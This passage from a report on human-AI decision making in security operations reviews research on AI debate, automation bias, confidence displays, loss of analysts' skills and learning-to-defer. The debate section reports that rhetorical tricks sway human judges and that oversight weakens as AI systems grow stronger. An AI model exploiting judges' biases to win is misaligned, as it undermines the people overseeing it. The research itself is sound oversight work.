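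However, this method rejects some correct arguments. It reliably accepts an argument only if small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. If an argument depends on 20 independent steps all being true, its conclusion is 82 per cent likely when each step is 99 per cent likely, but only 36 per cent likely when each is 95 per cent likely. A chain of 20 inferences about who wrote a piece of malware could easily fail this requirement, while a conclusion that 20 separate tests support could meet it. The theory is still changing, and the July 2026 version of the work corrects an error in how the main theorem defined the requirement.

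### Debates with human judges

The theorems assume that the judge gets the final point right, but in experiments people often don't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they couldn't see in full. But in 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

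Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about. Each AI debater made three statements of up to 100 words. People picked the true claim 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards. With a single AI adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. People who had read a debate were still wrong more than two times in five. They had also started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may have been chance.

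Judges' confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Those who rated it at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only 28 per cent of the judges. Combining several people's votes raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, while group discussion added nothing to what people had gained by reading the debate. An organisation could use votes for its most important decisions, though this would take several people's time.

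Prior beliefs affect how much a debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2 per cent among people with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7 per cent among sceptics. An intelligence analyst with a firm view of a foreign government may likewise be hard to correct.

Style can also sway a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a slanted early framing. This shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only rewrites that changed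 the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon may have less effect. But training an AI system to win debates could select for the tricks that sway judges.

Debates also take time. Liu and colleagues expected each session to last 15 minutes, including a practice round and questionnaires. The filter in the earlier example flags 101 alerts a day, and an analyst who spent 15 minutes on each would need about 25 hours.

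Stronger AI systems may be harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games, including debate. For a given difference in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as that system became stronger.

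### Evidence that the judge can't inspect

Debates about software can meet the assumptions fairly well. In an example from the work on prover-estimator debate, one AI system writes a program and another reviews it. They narrow their disagreement to which version of a software library is running on the live system, and a person looks it up. A debate about whether an attack route exists could end the same way, with the operator inspecting a firewall rule.

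This works because the operator can trust what they find. Irving and colleagues point out that debating a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden, and that the evidence debaters reveal must be true. But an intruder with full control of a server can rewrite its logs. In the counting example, the judge might then read a forged record and reach the wrong verdict, even though both debaters played perfectly.

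Chen and colleagues question the assumptions that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. Two copies of the same model are equally capable, but they may make the same mistakes. If the payroll rule is missing from the information they both receive, neither can raise it.

Intelligence assessments are even harder to check. Two AI systems could debate whether a foreign government is about to attack, and narrow their disagreement to whether one informant is honest, which the analyst can't look up. If the whole assessment depends on this informant, it also fails the requirement that small changes in probability should have little effect on the conclusion. The debate could still be useful, because the analyst would know which report most needs a second source.

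## When people rely on AI advice too much or too little

An operator rarely has time to check a recommendation fully, so they have to decide how far to rely on it. They can get this wrong in two ways:

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

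Researchers usually measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. An operator who accepts 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones has an over-reliance rate of 60 per cent (12 of 20) and an under-reliance rate of 5 per cent (4 of 80).

A high over-reliance rate doesn't always mean much harm. If only two of 100 recommendations are wrong, an operator who accepts them all has an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent but makes only two mistakes.

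### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alarm, instead of checking other evidence. It can lead to an error of commission, in which the operator acts on a false recommendation, such as disconnecting a healthy server because the software flagged it as compromised. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the software raised no alarm. The filter in the earlier example leaves 989,902 of a million alerts unflagged, and one of them comes from a real attack. An analyst who reads only flagged alerts will miss that alert.

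In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both errors in a simple flight simulation. Some people had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, they missed it more often than people who had no aid. They also followed false recommendations that fully reliable instruments contradicted.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Both tendencies have contributed to deaths in air defence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot missile batteries, in which three people died. The batteries' automated tracking and identification systems made errors, and the crews' organisation routinely defaulted to the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in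 Judgment?*, give the American warship USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. In 1988 it shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### When checking is worth the effort

Some psychologists treat over-reliance as an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that it is a choice, though often an unconscious one. As in resource rationality, people weigh the benefit of checking against the effort. In a simple version, checking is worthwhile when

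chance that the advice is wrong × chance that a check reveals this × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose an AI system recommends closing alerts, and 5 per cent of its recommendations are wrong. A check takes 10 minutes and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, and each mistake that gets through does as much harm as losing 500 minutes of work. A check then prevents an average loss of 20 minutes, which is more than the time it takes, so it is worth doing. If the system improves until only 1 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, a check prevents an average loss of just 4 minutes, and a sensible analyst stops checking. The better system saves the analyst time, but uncaught mistakes still make up 1 per cent of recommendations, as they did when the analyst checked and missed a fifth of the 5 per cent.

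This fits a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

The calculation also differs for the analyst and the employer. The analyst does the work of checking, while the employer suffers most of the damage from a missed attack. An analyst can therefore make a reasonable choice about their own effort and still check less than the employer needs.

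Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people in total, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. The AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

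On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the drawn route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers, and at 25 by 25 it made no clear difference. At 50 by 50, people shown the route accepted wrong answers less often and chose the correct exit more often. Solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking a drawn route, but in a large maze the route saves a lot of searching.

The form of the explanation mattered too. A written list of turns, which people had to trace through the maze themselves, was no better than no explanation. In another version, the route changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, 114 people working on large mazes accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

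### Why mental effort feels costly

It is less clear why checking should feel unpleasant to someone who is being paid for the time anyway. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, a July 2026 review by Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, compares several theories using a memory task. People watch a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter a certain number of places earlier. As that number rises, they report more effort. Some give up money or even choose physical pain to avoid the hardest versions.

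One theory is that many mental tasks share the same limited resources, so doing one means giving up others. An analyst who concentrates on one alert can't think properly about the next. The theory also explains why people dislike switching between tasks, as an analyst must when a check involves three different programs.

A second theory comes from information theory. It holds that effort grows with how far people have to revise their beliefs, which researchers can measure as

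Σ new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Raising the chance that a server is compromised from 5 to 24 per cent, as in the earlier example, takes about 0.3 bits. Raising it from 5 to 65 per cent takes about 1.9. If analysts start out believing the AI, this theory implies that concluding it is wrong should feel harder than concluding it is right.

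A third theory concerns how hard it is to steer the brain's networks from one state of activity to another. Otto and colleagues find no consensus among these theories. They also point out that how much effort people feel depends partly on context, not only on how demanding the task is. An employer can make a recommendation easier to check without knowing which theory is right, for example by putting the relevant log entries next to it.

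### Advice on harder tasks

Most experiments on AI advice use fairly simple tasks. In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023) reviewed 127 articles from 2019 to 2022 and found that most of the tasks were of low or medium complexity and that few articles considered task complexity.

In *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2024), the same researchers varied complexity themselves. They had 258 people plan trips with advice from an AI that was wrong on one trip in three. Participants had to consider 4, 8 or 12 features of each route, such as fares and traffic. Some planned for the present with exact figures, while others planned for two weeks later with only ranges and probabilities. On complex and uncertain tasks, people relied on the AI more but were worse at telling its good advice from its bad. Their reported trust in it did not change, so asking operators whether they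 trust a tool may reveal little about how they use it.

In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) ran a similar experiment with 256 people working in pairs. Each person first chose alone from ten routes. The pair then discussed their choices, saw the AI's recommendation and agreed on a final answer. The AI was again right on two trips out of three.

| Task | Correct before discussion and advice | Correct at the end | Agreed with the AI |
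|---|---|---|---|
| 4 constraints | 76% | 79% | 56% |
| 8 constraints | 55% | 62% | 51% |
| Exact information | 87% | 91% | 65% |
| Ranges and probabilities | 45% | 51% | 43% |

More constraints made people less accurate but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI. Uncertainty lowered both accuracy and agreement. A pair that followed the AI every time would have been right on 67 per cent of trips. Pairs with exact information did much better than this, and pairs with only ranges and probabilities did much worse. The pairs with only ranges and probabilities agreed with the AI on 43 per cent of trips, so they must have rejected more than a third of its correct recommendations.

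The two experiments had different results on whether people follow AI advice more when a task is hard. Working in pairs may explain the difference, because a partner offers a second opinion that competes with the AI's. In both experiments, people used the advice poorly on uncertain tasks, where they had the most to gain from using it well.

### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, relied on advice in a military task. Participants learned which features distinguished their own country's aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser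 as extensively tested or still being tested.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after seeing advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. It was about 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while those who know more also understand its limits.

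However, this curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows who relied on the AI most but not who was wrong to rely on it. The advice was right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a question with two possible answers, and participants had no way of knowing this.

People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) also reports that people's beliefs about themselves and about the AI's reliability affect how they use its advice.

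### Explanations

The maze experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but these explanations were easy to check, because anyone could see whether the drawn route crossed a wall. When an explanation for closing an alert is wrong, such as "this resembles normal administrator activity", a reader can't see the error just by looking at it.

In most earlier experiments, explanations didn't help. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe tasks in which people answered questions about a text or estimated the calories in a meal. Reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check it. In some experiments, explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

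Even a good explanation takes time to read. If the filter flags 101 alerts a day and each explanation takes a minute, an analyst spends an hour and 41 minutes reading them. Reading them saves time if each one replaces a five-minute investigation, but not if the analyst still has to investigate.

### Displayed confidence

A confidence score takes almost no time to read. In principle, an operator can use it to decide which recommendations to check, as long as it is calibrated, meaning that advice scored at 90 per cent is right 90 per cent of the time.

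In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested AI confidence scores in a task where people predicted strangers' incomes. People followed the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, as they should. But their final predictions were no more accurate, because they had little knowledge of their own to contribute where the AI was unsure. A SOC analyst might do better if they know something relevant that the AI doesn't, such as that the payroll server always restarts on Thursdays.

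Some confidence scores measure how likely a program is to choose an action, not how likely that action is to be right. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people command aircraft in a naval battle game, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Half of them saw a confidence score with each recommendation. The score was based on the probability with which the adviser's program chose that action, so a badly trained program can give a bad action a high score.

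Players also had trouble learning which adviser to rely on. They made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score only when the game ended. After a loss they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the result. A SOC analyst who learns about a missed intrusion months later will find it even harder to tell which recommendation was at fault.

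Operators may also judge a tool by how thoroughly someone says it has been tested. Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. The researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, but paying attention to testing is sensible only if the claims about it are true.

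### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, designs that make people think before they accept advice. Others make people wait for the recommendation or ask for it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared such designs in 2021. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted wrong advice less often, but also correct advice less often. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so operators may try to get around those designs.

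Answering before seeing the AI's advice takes a lot of time. In the trip-planning experiment with pairs, people spent about 380 seconds on their own answer and only about 100 more deciding on a final answer after seeing the AI's advice. No group saw the AI's advice first, so the experiment can't show whether those 380 seconds improved the result. A SOC that required a full investigation before showing the AI's verdict would get a second opinion, but it wouldn't save the analyst any time.

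This design does not eliminate over-reliance either. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and some still abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. The design also does not help with errors of omission when the AI decides which alerts an analyst sees. Someone has to check a sample of the alerts the AI did not flag to catch those errors.

### Training and experience

The West Point experiment is the most direct evidence on military training. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, of similar age, who had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer. After adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public.

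This doesn't prove that training made the difference, because people weren't assigned to West Point at random and the academy selects its students. The cadets were Americans who took part in 2025, while the public came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets had also scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The adjustment accounted for this, but it can't account for every difference between the groups.

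Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all the trials they analysed. Only about half of the advice was correct, so this would mean people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The true figure is probably much lower. The number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and had nothing to change. The experiment is therefore better evidence about over-reliance than under-reliance.

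Experience with AI doesn't reliably improve performance either. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people worked with AI help on a complex task split into steps. Those who knew more about language models reported more trust in the system but did not necessarily get better results with it. People who were more inclined to trust technology relied on the AI more and were worse at keeping their own answer when it was right.

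### Whether analysts lose their skills

Every remedy that asks operators to judge the AI's advice assumes that they still have the skill to judge it. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a survey by Swimlane, which sells security automation. It covered 500 security staff and managers in the United States and Britain, all at organisations that use AI. Forty-three per cent said they spent less time on repetitive work, and 24 per cent said AI had limited their ability to build skills.

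The survey also found that 92 per cent of respondents were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but it did not test whether they could. People's confidence was a poor guide to their performance on knapsack problems, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be a better guide here.

Stronger evidence comes from other professions. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI, some before its introduction and some after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

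Automation may erode some skills more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were still fairly good, but many had trouble keeping track of their position, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A security analyst's work is much more like these mental tasks than like hand-flying.

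New analysts may never acquire the skills in the first place. Swimlane's chief executive, Cody Cornell, pointed out that routine work is one of the ways analysts learn the fundamentals. Someone who has investigated hundreds of harmless logins knows what a normal one looks like, and can notice when an AI calls a strange one normal. An employer could preserve some of this practice by having junior analysts investigate ten alerts a day without AI, which would take 50 minutes at five minutes each. It would also need to test their skills directly, because job satisfaction may not reveal a lack of skill. In Swimlane's survey, people who said AI had limited their skills were about as satisfied with their jobs as those who said it had improved their skills.

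## How to decide which work goes to people and which to AI

The oldest well-known method for dividing work between people and machines is a list of what each does better. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compiled it in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* for the American board planning the future of air traffic control. Later methods are more precise, and the most recent calculate for each case whether software should decide it or pass it to a person.

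### Fitts's list

The list has 11 entries. People are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from examples to a general rule, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

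Parts of the 1951 list by Fitts and colleagues still give sensible advice. Under those entries, software would calculate which patches fit in the maintenance window, and a person would judge whether tonight is a bad night to restart the payroll server. Other entries are out of date because nobody had then built a machine that could reason from examples to a general rule, and a classifier trained on old alerts now does this. Fitts and colleagues expected such changes and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do.

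People still write such lists. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), which set out a research agenda for American intelligence analysis, referred to human capabilities that presumably no machine could ever replace. Relying on that presumption is risky in a plan that has to last ten years.

The method itself has also drawn objections. In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that comparing people with machines means describing people as machines, and that engineers can usually build a better machine for any job they can describe that way. In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected that automating a task also changes the work that remains. For instance, if software closes all the easy alerts, analysts spend the whole shift on doubtful ones.

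The list's defenders reply that it was never meant as instructions, and that it captures the main reason organisations automate work, which is that machines do it better. They may be right, but the list doesn't help much with security decisions because it assigns whole kinds of work to people or machines. "Planning" can mean choosing among three patches or among 40 that interact, and the best planner may differ between the two.

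### Four stages and ten levels

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided each task into four stages, which an organisation can automate to different degrees. Take the earlier example of the suspicious login to an executive's account:

| Stage | Work on this alert |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collect the login record, the device's details and the executive's travel bookings |
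| Analysing information | Estimate the chance that the login is a theft |
| Deciding | Choose between ignoring it, phoning the executive and locking the account |
| Acting | Lock the account |

They also described ten levels of automation, based on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. For the decision to lock the account, the levels would be:

1. The software offers no help.
2. It lists every possible response.
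3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends locking the account.
5. It locks the account if the analyst approves.
6. It locks the account after ten minutes unless the analyst objects.
7. It locks the account and then tells the analyst.
8. It locks the account and tells the analyst only if asked.
9. It locks the account and tells the analyst only if it is programmed to in such a case.
10. It locks the account without involving the analyst at all.

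Parasuraman and colleagues suggested choosing a level for each stage by looking first at the effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, over-reliance and loss of skill, and then at how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. They were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than decisions with serious consequences. On that advice, software might do nearly all the work on the login up to the estimate, then stop at level 4 or 5.

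The level on paper can differ from the level in practice. If alerts wait an average of two hours in the queue, an analyst with ten minutes to object will usually be too late, so level 6 works like level 7. Similarly, the filter described earlier flags about 101 of 10,000 daily alerts and in effect closes the other 9,899 without notifying anyone, even if the organisation using it says that analysts make every decision.

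The same stages apply to intelligence analysis. In the National Academies' proposal, software learns what an analyst looks for, suggests new material, and searches for evidence for and against the leading hypotheses. The analyst rates the hypotheses and picks one, and the software drafts the report. The analyst still decides, but software that learns from an analyst's ratings could learn to supply whatever supports the analyst's existing view.

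A designer can use the stages and levels to describe almost any division of work between people and AI, but they include no rule for choosing which alerts should get level 5 and which should get level 7.

### Automation, augmentation and collaboration

SOC researchers now often use a simpler scheme with three modes, developed largely at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. As CSIRO's *CINTEL for Cybersecurity* describes it, software handles routine alerts by itself (automation), helps an expert decide faster on others (augmentation), and explores complex, novel threats with the expert (collaboration).

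*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a system that can work in the first mode. It ranks alerts and can take over triage decisions from analysts. Collaboration is much rarer. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening and found collaboration "largely unrealized".

*A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) describes how an alert moves between the modes. A program called a rejector checks whether the alert resembles the classifier's training data. If it does, the classifier decides. Otherwise, the alert goes to an expert with the reasons for passing it on. An expert who can't settle it starts a joint investigation with an AI system, in which either can suggest the next analysis.

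The test used KDDCup99, an old collection of network attacks. The classifier had learned five types of attack and scored 99.5 per cent on those, but only 33.4 per cent when the test included types it had never seen. Adding a simulated expert raised the score to 35.2 per cent. The gain was small because only 5,012 attacks were of types that the expert could recognise and the classifier couldn't, while 107,474 were of types that neither knew.

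With collaboration, the score rose to as much as 96.2 per cent. The researchers assumed that collaboration succeeds 50 to 100 per cent of the time rather than measuring how often it does, so the high score is mostly a result of that assumption. In a smaller test, copies of GPT-4 played both the analyst and the AI partner and discussed one example of each of seven attack types. The best pair scored 85.7 per cent, or six points out of seven, with half a point for advising caution. No human analyst took part in either test.

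The low score for deferral is still informative. Passing a case to a person works only if the person knows something useful about it.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer makes this condition part of the calculation. It means training a system to decide which cases it handles and which it passes to a person. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, define the problem with these parts:

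- *X* is what the software can see about a case, and *Z* is what the person can see, which may include other information.
- *Y* is the right answer.
- *m*(*X*) is the answer of the predictor, the part of the software that classifies cases.
- *h*(*Z*) is the person's answer.
- *r*(*X*) is the deferral rule. It is 1 if the software passes the case to the person and 0 if it keeps it.

The aim is to find the *m* and *r* that

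minimise P[(1 − *r*(*X*)) × *m*(*X*) + *r*(*X*) × *h*(*Z*) ≠ *Y*]

subject to P[*r*(*X*) = 1] ≤ β

The expression in square brackets selects the predictor's answer when *r* is 0 and the person's when *r* is 1. The loss is therefore the share of all cases that the team gets wrong. The second line caps the person's workload. If β is 0.1, the software can pass at most a tenth of the cases to the person.

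If the software can hand any number of cases to a person, it should hand over each case that the person is more likely than the predictor to get right, given the information available to the software. If the number is capped, it should hand over the cases where the person's advantage over the predictor is greatest.

Rejection learning, an older method than learning to defer, hands a case to a person whenever the predictor's confidence is low. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that this ignores how well the person would do. The two methods give the same result if people do equally well on every case, which they rarely do.

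### A thousand alerts

Suppose an AI system classifies 1,000 alerts, 900 with high confidence and 100 with low confidence. It is right on 99 per cent of the high-confidence alerts and 60 per cent of the low-confidence ones. Working alone, it gets 891 + 60 = 951 right.

| Who decides the 100 doubtful alerts | Right on doubtful alerts | Right in total |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60 | 951 |
| Analysts who are right 90% of the time | 90 | 981 |
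| Analysts who are right 60% of the time | 60 | 951 |
| Analysts who are right 50% of the time | 50 | 941 |

At five minutes each, the 100 alerts take more than eight hours of analysts' time. That time yields 30 more correct decisions in the second row, or one for about every 17 minutes of work, and none in the third. If the better analysts had time for only 50 of the doubtful alerts, the total would be 891 + 45 + 30 = 966.

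In the third row, the analysts and the AI are each right 60 per cent of the time, but possibly on different alerts. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them is right on about 84 of the 100. A deferral rule that chose the correct answer whenever either had it would get 975 right in total. In practice, the rule would need a visible feature that separates the alerts analysts handle better from those the AI handles better, such as whether an alert comes from the payroll system. If the analysts and the AI fail on the same alerts, no rule for choosing between them can increase the number of correct answers.

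The choice between the second row and the third depends on why an alert is doubtful. Passing on the executive's login is worthwhile because an analyst can get the missing fact by phone. But if a solver runs out of time on 40 interacting patches, the planner who receives the problem has the same facts and much less computing power, and people also do worse as problems get harder to compute.

This suggests that passing hard cases to a person helps when the person has context that the software lacks, and may not help when the case is hard for both to compute. This is an inference from the arithmetic and from experiments on puzzles, and tests on security alerts have not established it. If it is right, a low confidence score alone doesn't justify passing a case to a person, because the score doesn't show whether the software lacks facts or computation.

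### Costs and limited time

Every mistake counts equally in the example, but a missed attack usually does far more harm than a needless check. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and always reveals an attack if there is one, and a missed attack does as much harm as losing 5,000 minutes of work. Closing an alert unchecked then makes sense only if the chance of an attack is below 0.1 per cent. An alert with a 99 per cent chance of being harmless still needs a check, because the remaining 1 per cent is ten times that threshold.

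*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports simulations of this problem on a public data set of network attacks. Confidence displays that didn't reflect how serious each kind of mistake was led to many more missed attacks. Displays adjusted to reflect this reduced losses, weighted by seriousness, by orders of magnitude. The simulations didn't include human analysts, and the paper proposes a study with them as a next step.

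Alves and colleagues extend learning to defer to teams of several analysts and to mistakes with different costs. Their system has a classifier, a second model that predicts how likely each analyst is to be right on each case, and a solver that assigns cases to minimise the expected cost of mistakes without giving anyone more than they can handle. An organisation can train the system on ordinary records, in which only one analyst has judged each case. In tests with nine simulated analysts reviewing possible bank fraud, it cut the average cost of mistakes by 8.4 per cent compared with other methods.

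If each analyst can take a fixed number of cases, a computer can assign them easily, for the same reason that it can easily assign interceptors when no threat may receive more than one. If cases take different amounts of time, choosing which to pass on becomes a knapsack problem, with alerts in place of patches. The problem is still easy in practice when the analyst has an hour. With 400 alerts, one analyst and review times in half-minutes, a computer can solve it using a table of about 48,000 entries.

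### Why the best rule is hard to find

All this assumes the system already has a good predictor and deferral rule. Mozannar and colleagues proved that finding the best pair can be NP-hard.

A linear predictor adds up weighted features of a case and compares the total with a threshold, and a linear deferral rule does the same. With two features, each amounts to drawing a straight line on a chart and treating the cases on either side differently. A computer can easily find one line that separates attacks from harmless alerts if such a line exists. Finding a good predictor and deferral rule together is hard, even if some pair would make no mistakes. No fast method can guarantee a pair that beats coin-tossing by any fixed margin unless NP equals RP, the class of yes-or-no problems that fast randomised methods can solve with a small chance of answering "no" when the correct answer is "yes". Most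 researchers doubt that NP equals RP.

The proof starts from the problem of finding two lines from examples, where an alert is an attack only if it lies on the right side of both. This problem is already known to be hard. Now suppose an analyst calls every alert harmless. A team with this analyst reports an attack only when the deferral rule doesn't send the alert to the analyst and the predictor flags it, so the team's answers also depend on two lines. A fast way to find a good predictor and deferral rule for this analyst would therefore also find the original two lines.

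Few analysts are that bad, and this result, like other NP-hardness results, concerns the worst case. It also covers only linear pairs. Mozannar and colleagues give an exact method that uses an integer programming solver, with two yes-or-no variables for each past case. It works for moderately large problems. For larger ones, they offer a faster method that performed well in their tests but isn't guaranteed to find the best pair.

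Training the predictor together with the rule that assigns cases lets the predictor specialise in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues object that such a predictor is weakest on the cases it is meant to pass to analysts. If half the analysts are off sick, the software has to decide those cases itself. They therefore train the predictor and the model of the analysts separately, and show that with enough data and suitable models the result approaches the best rule. For a SOC with a thin night shift, separate training seems the safer choice, even if it loses some accuracy on a normal day.

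### Deferral tested on SOC alerts

*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) simulated 12 weeks in a SOC that received about 400 alerts an hour. Four classifiers ranked each alert from normal to critical. One analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, which took from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one.

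The researchers compared two deferral rules. A fixed rule passed an alert to the analyst unless at least three of the four classifiers agreed. An adaptive rule learned from the analyst's corrections which alerts to pass on. On the UNSW-NB15 data set, the classifiers alone ranked 84.1 per cent of critical alerts correctly. The fixed rule raised this to 86.4 per cent, and the adaptive rule to 97.7 per cent for the alerts it had time to process, which was nearly all of them. The adaptive rule also passed on fewer alerts as it learned, down from about 16 an hour to 10.

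On the other data set, CICIDS2017, the analyst's time ran out with 37 per cent of the critical alerts still unprocessed. The adaptive system correctly ranked every critical alert it processed. The rest kept the classifiers' ranking, which was right only 62.4 per cent of the time, so about 86 per cent of all critical alerts were ranked correctly.

The fixed rule did no better on critical alerts than the classifiers alone. According to Jalalvand and colleagues, it used much of the analyst's time on normal alerts and left severe ones unreviewed. It raised far fewer false alarms than the adaptive rule, with 48 against 992 in a matched comparison. In a SOC, the adaptive rule would usually be worth the extra false alarms, but that depends on how much harm a missed attack would do.

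These tests can't show whether real analysts would improve the results, because the simulated analyst judged every doubtful alert correctly. They measured how well the software uses those answers. For that reason, Ndichu and colleagues put the work in their weakest class of evidence. Attacks are also far rarer in practice than in the test data.

A real analyst's mistakes could also spread, because the system stores each correction and applies it to matching alerts later. If a tired analyst marks a stealthy intrusion as normal, the software will treat every identical alert as normal until someone notices. Jalalvand and colleagues suggest having several analysts review an alert before the system stores the answer, but this would take more of the time that deferral is meant to save.

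The standard theory has a related weakness, because Mozannar and colleagues treat the person as a fixed predictor who gives the same answers whatever the software does. Dekker and Woods's objection to Fitts's list also applies here. Once the software handles the easy alerts, analysts see a different mix, with more real threats and fewer reminders of what normal activity looks like. They may be more or less accurate on this mix than on the old one, so the SOC would have to keep measuring their accuracy.

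### Responsibility, law and speed

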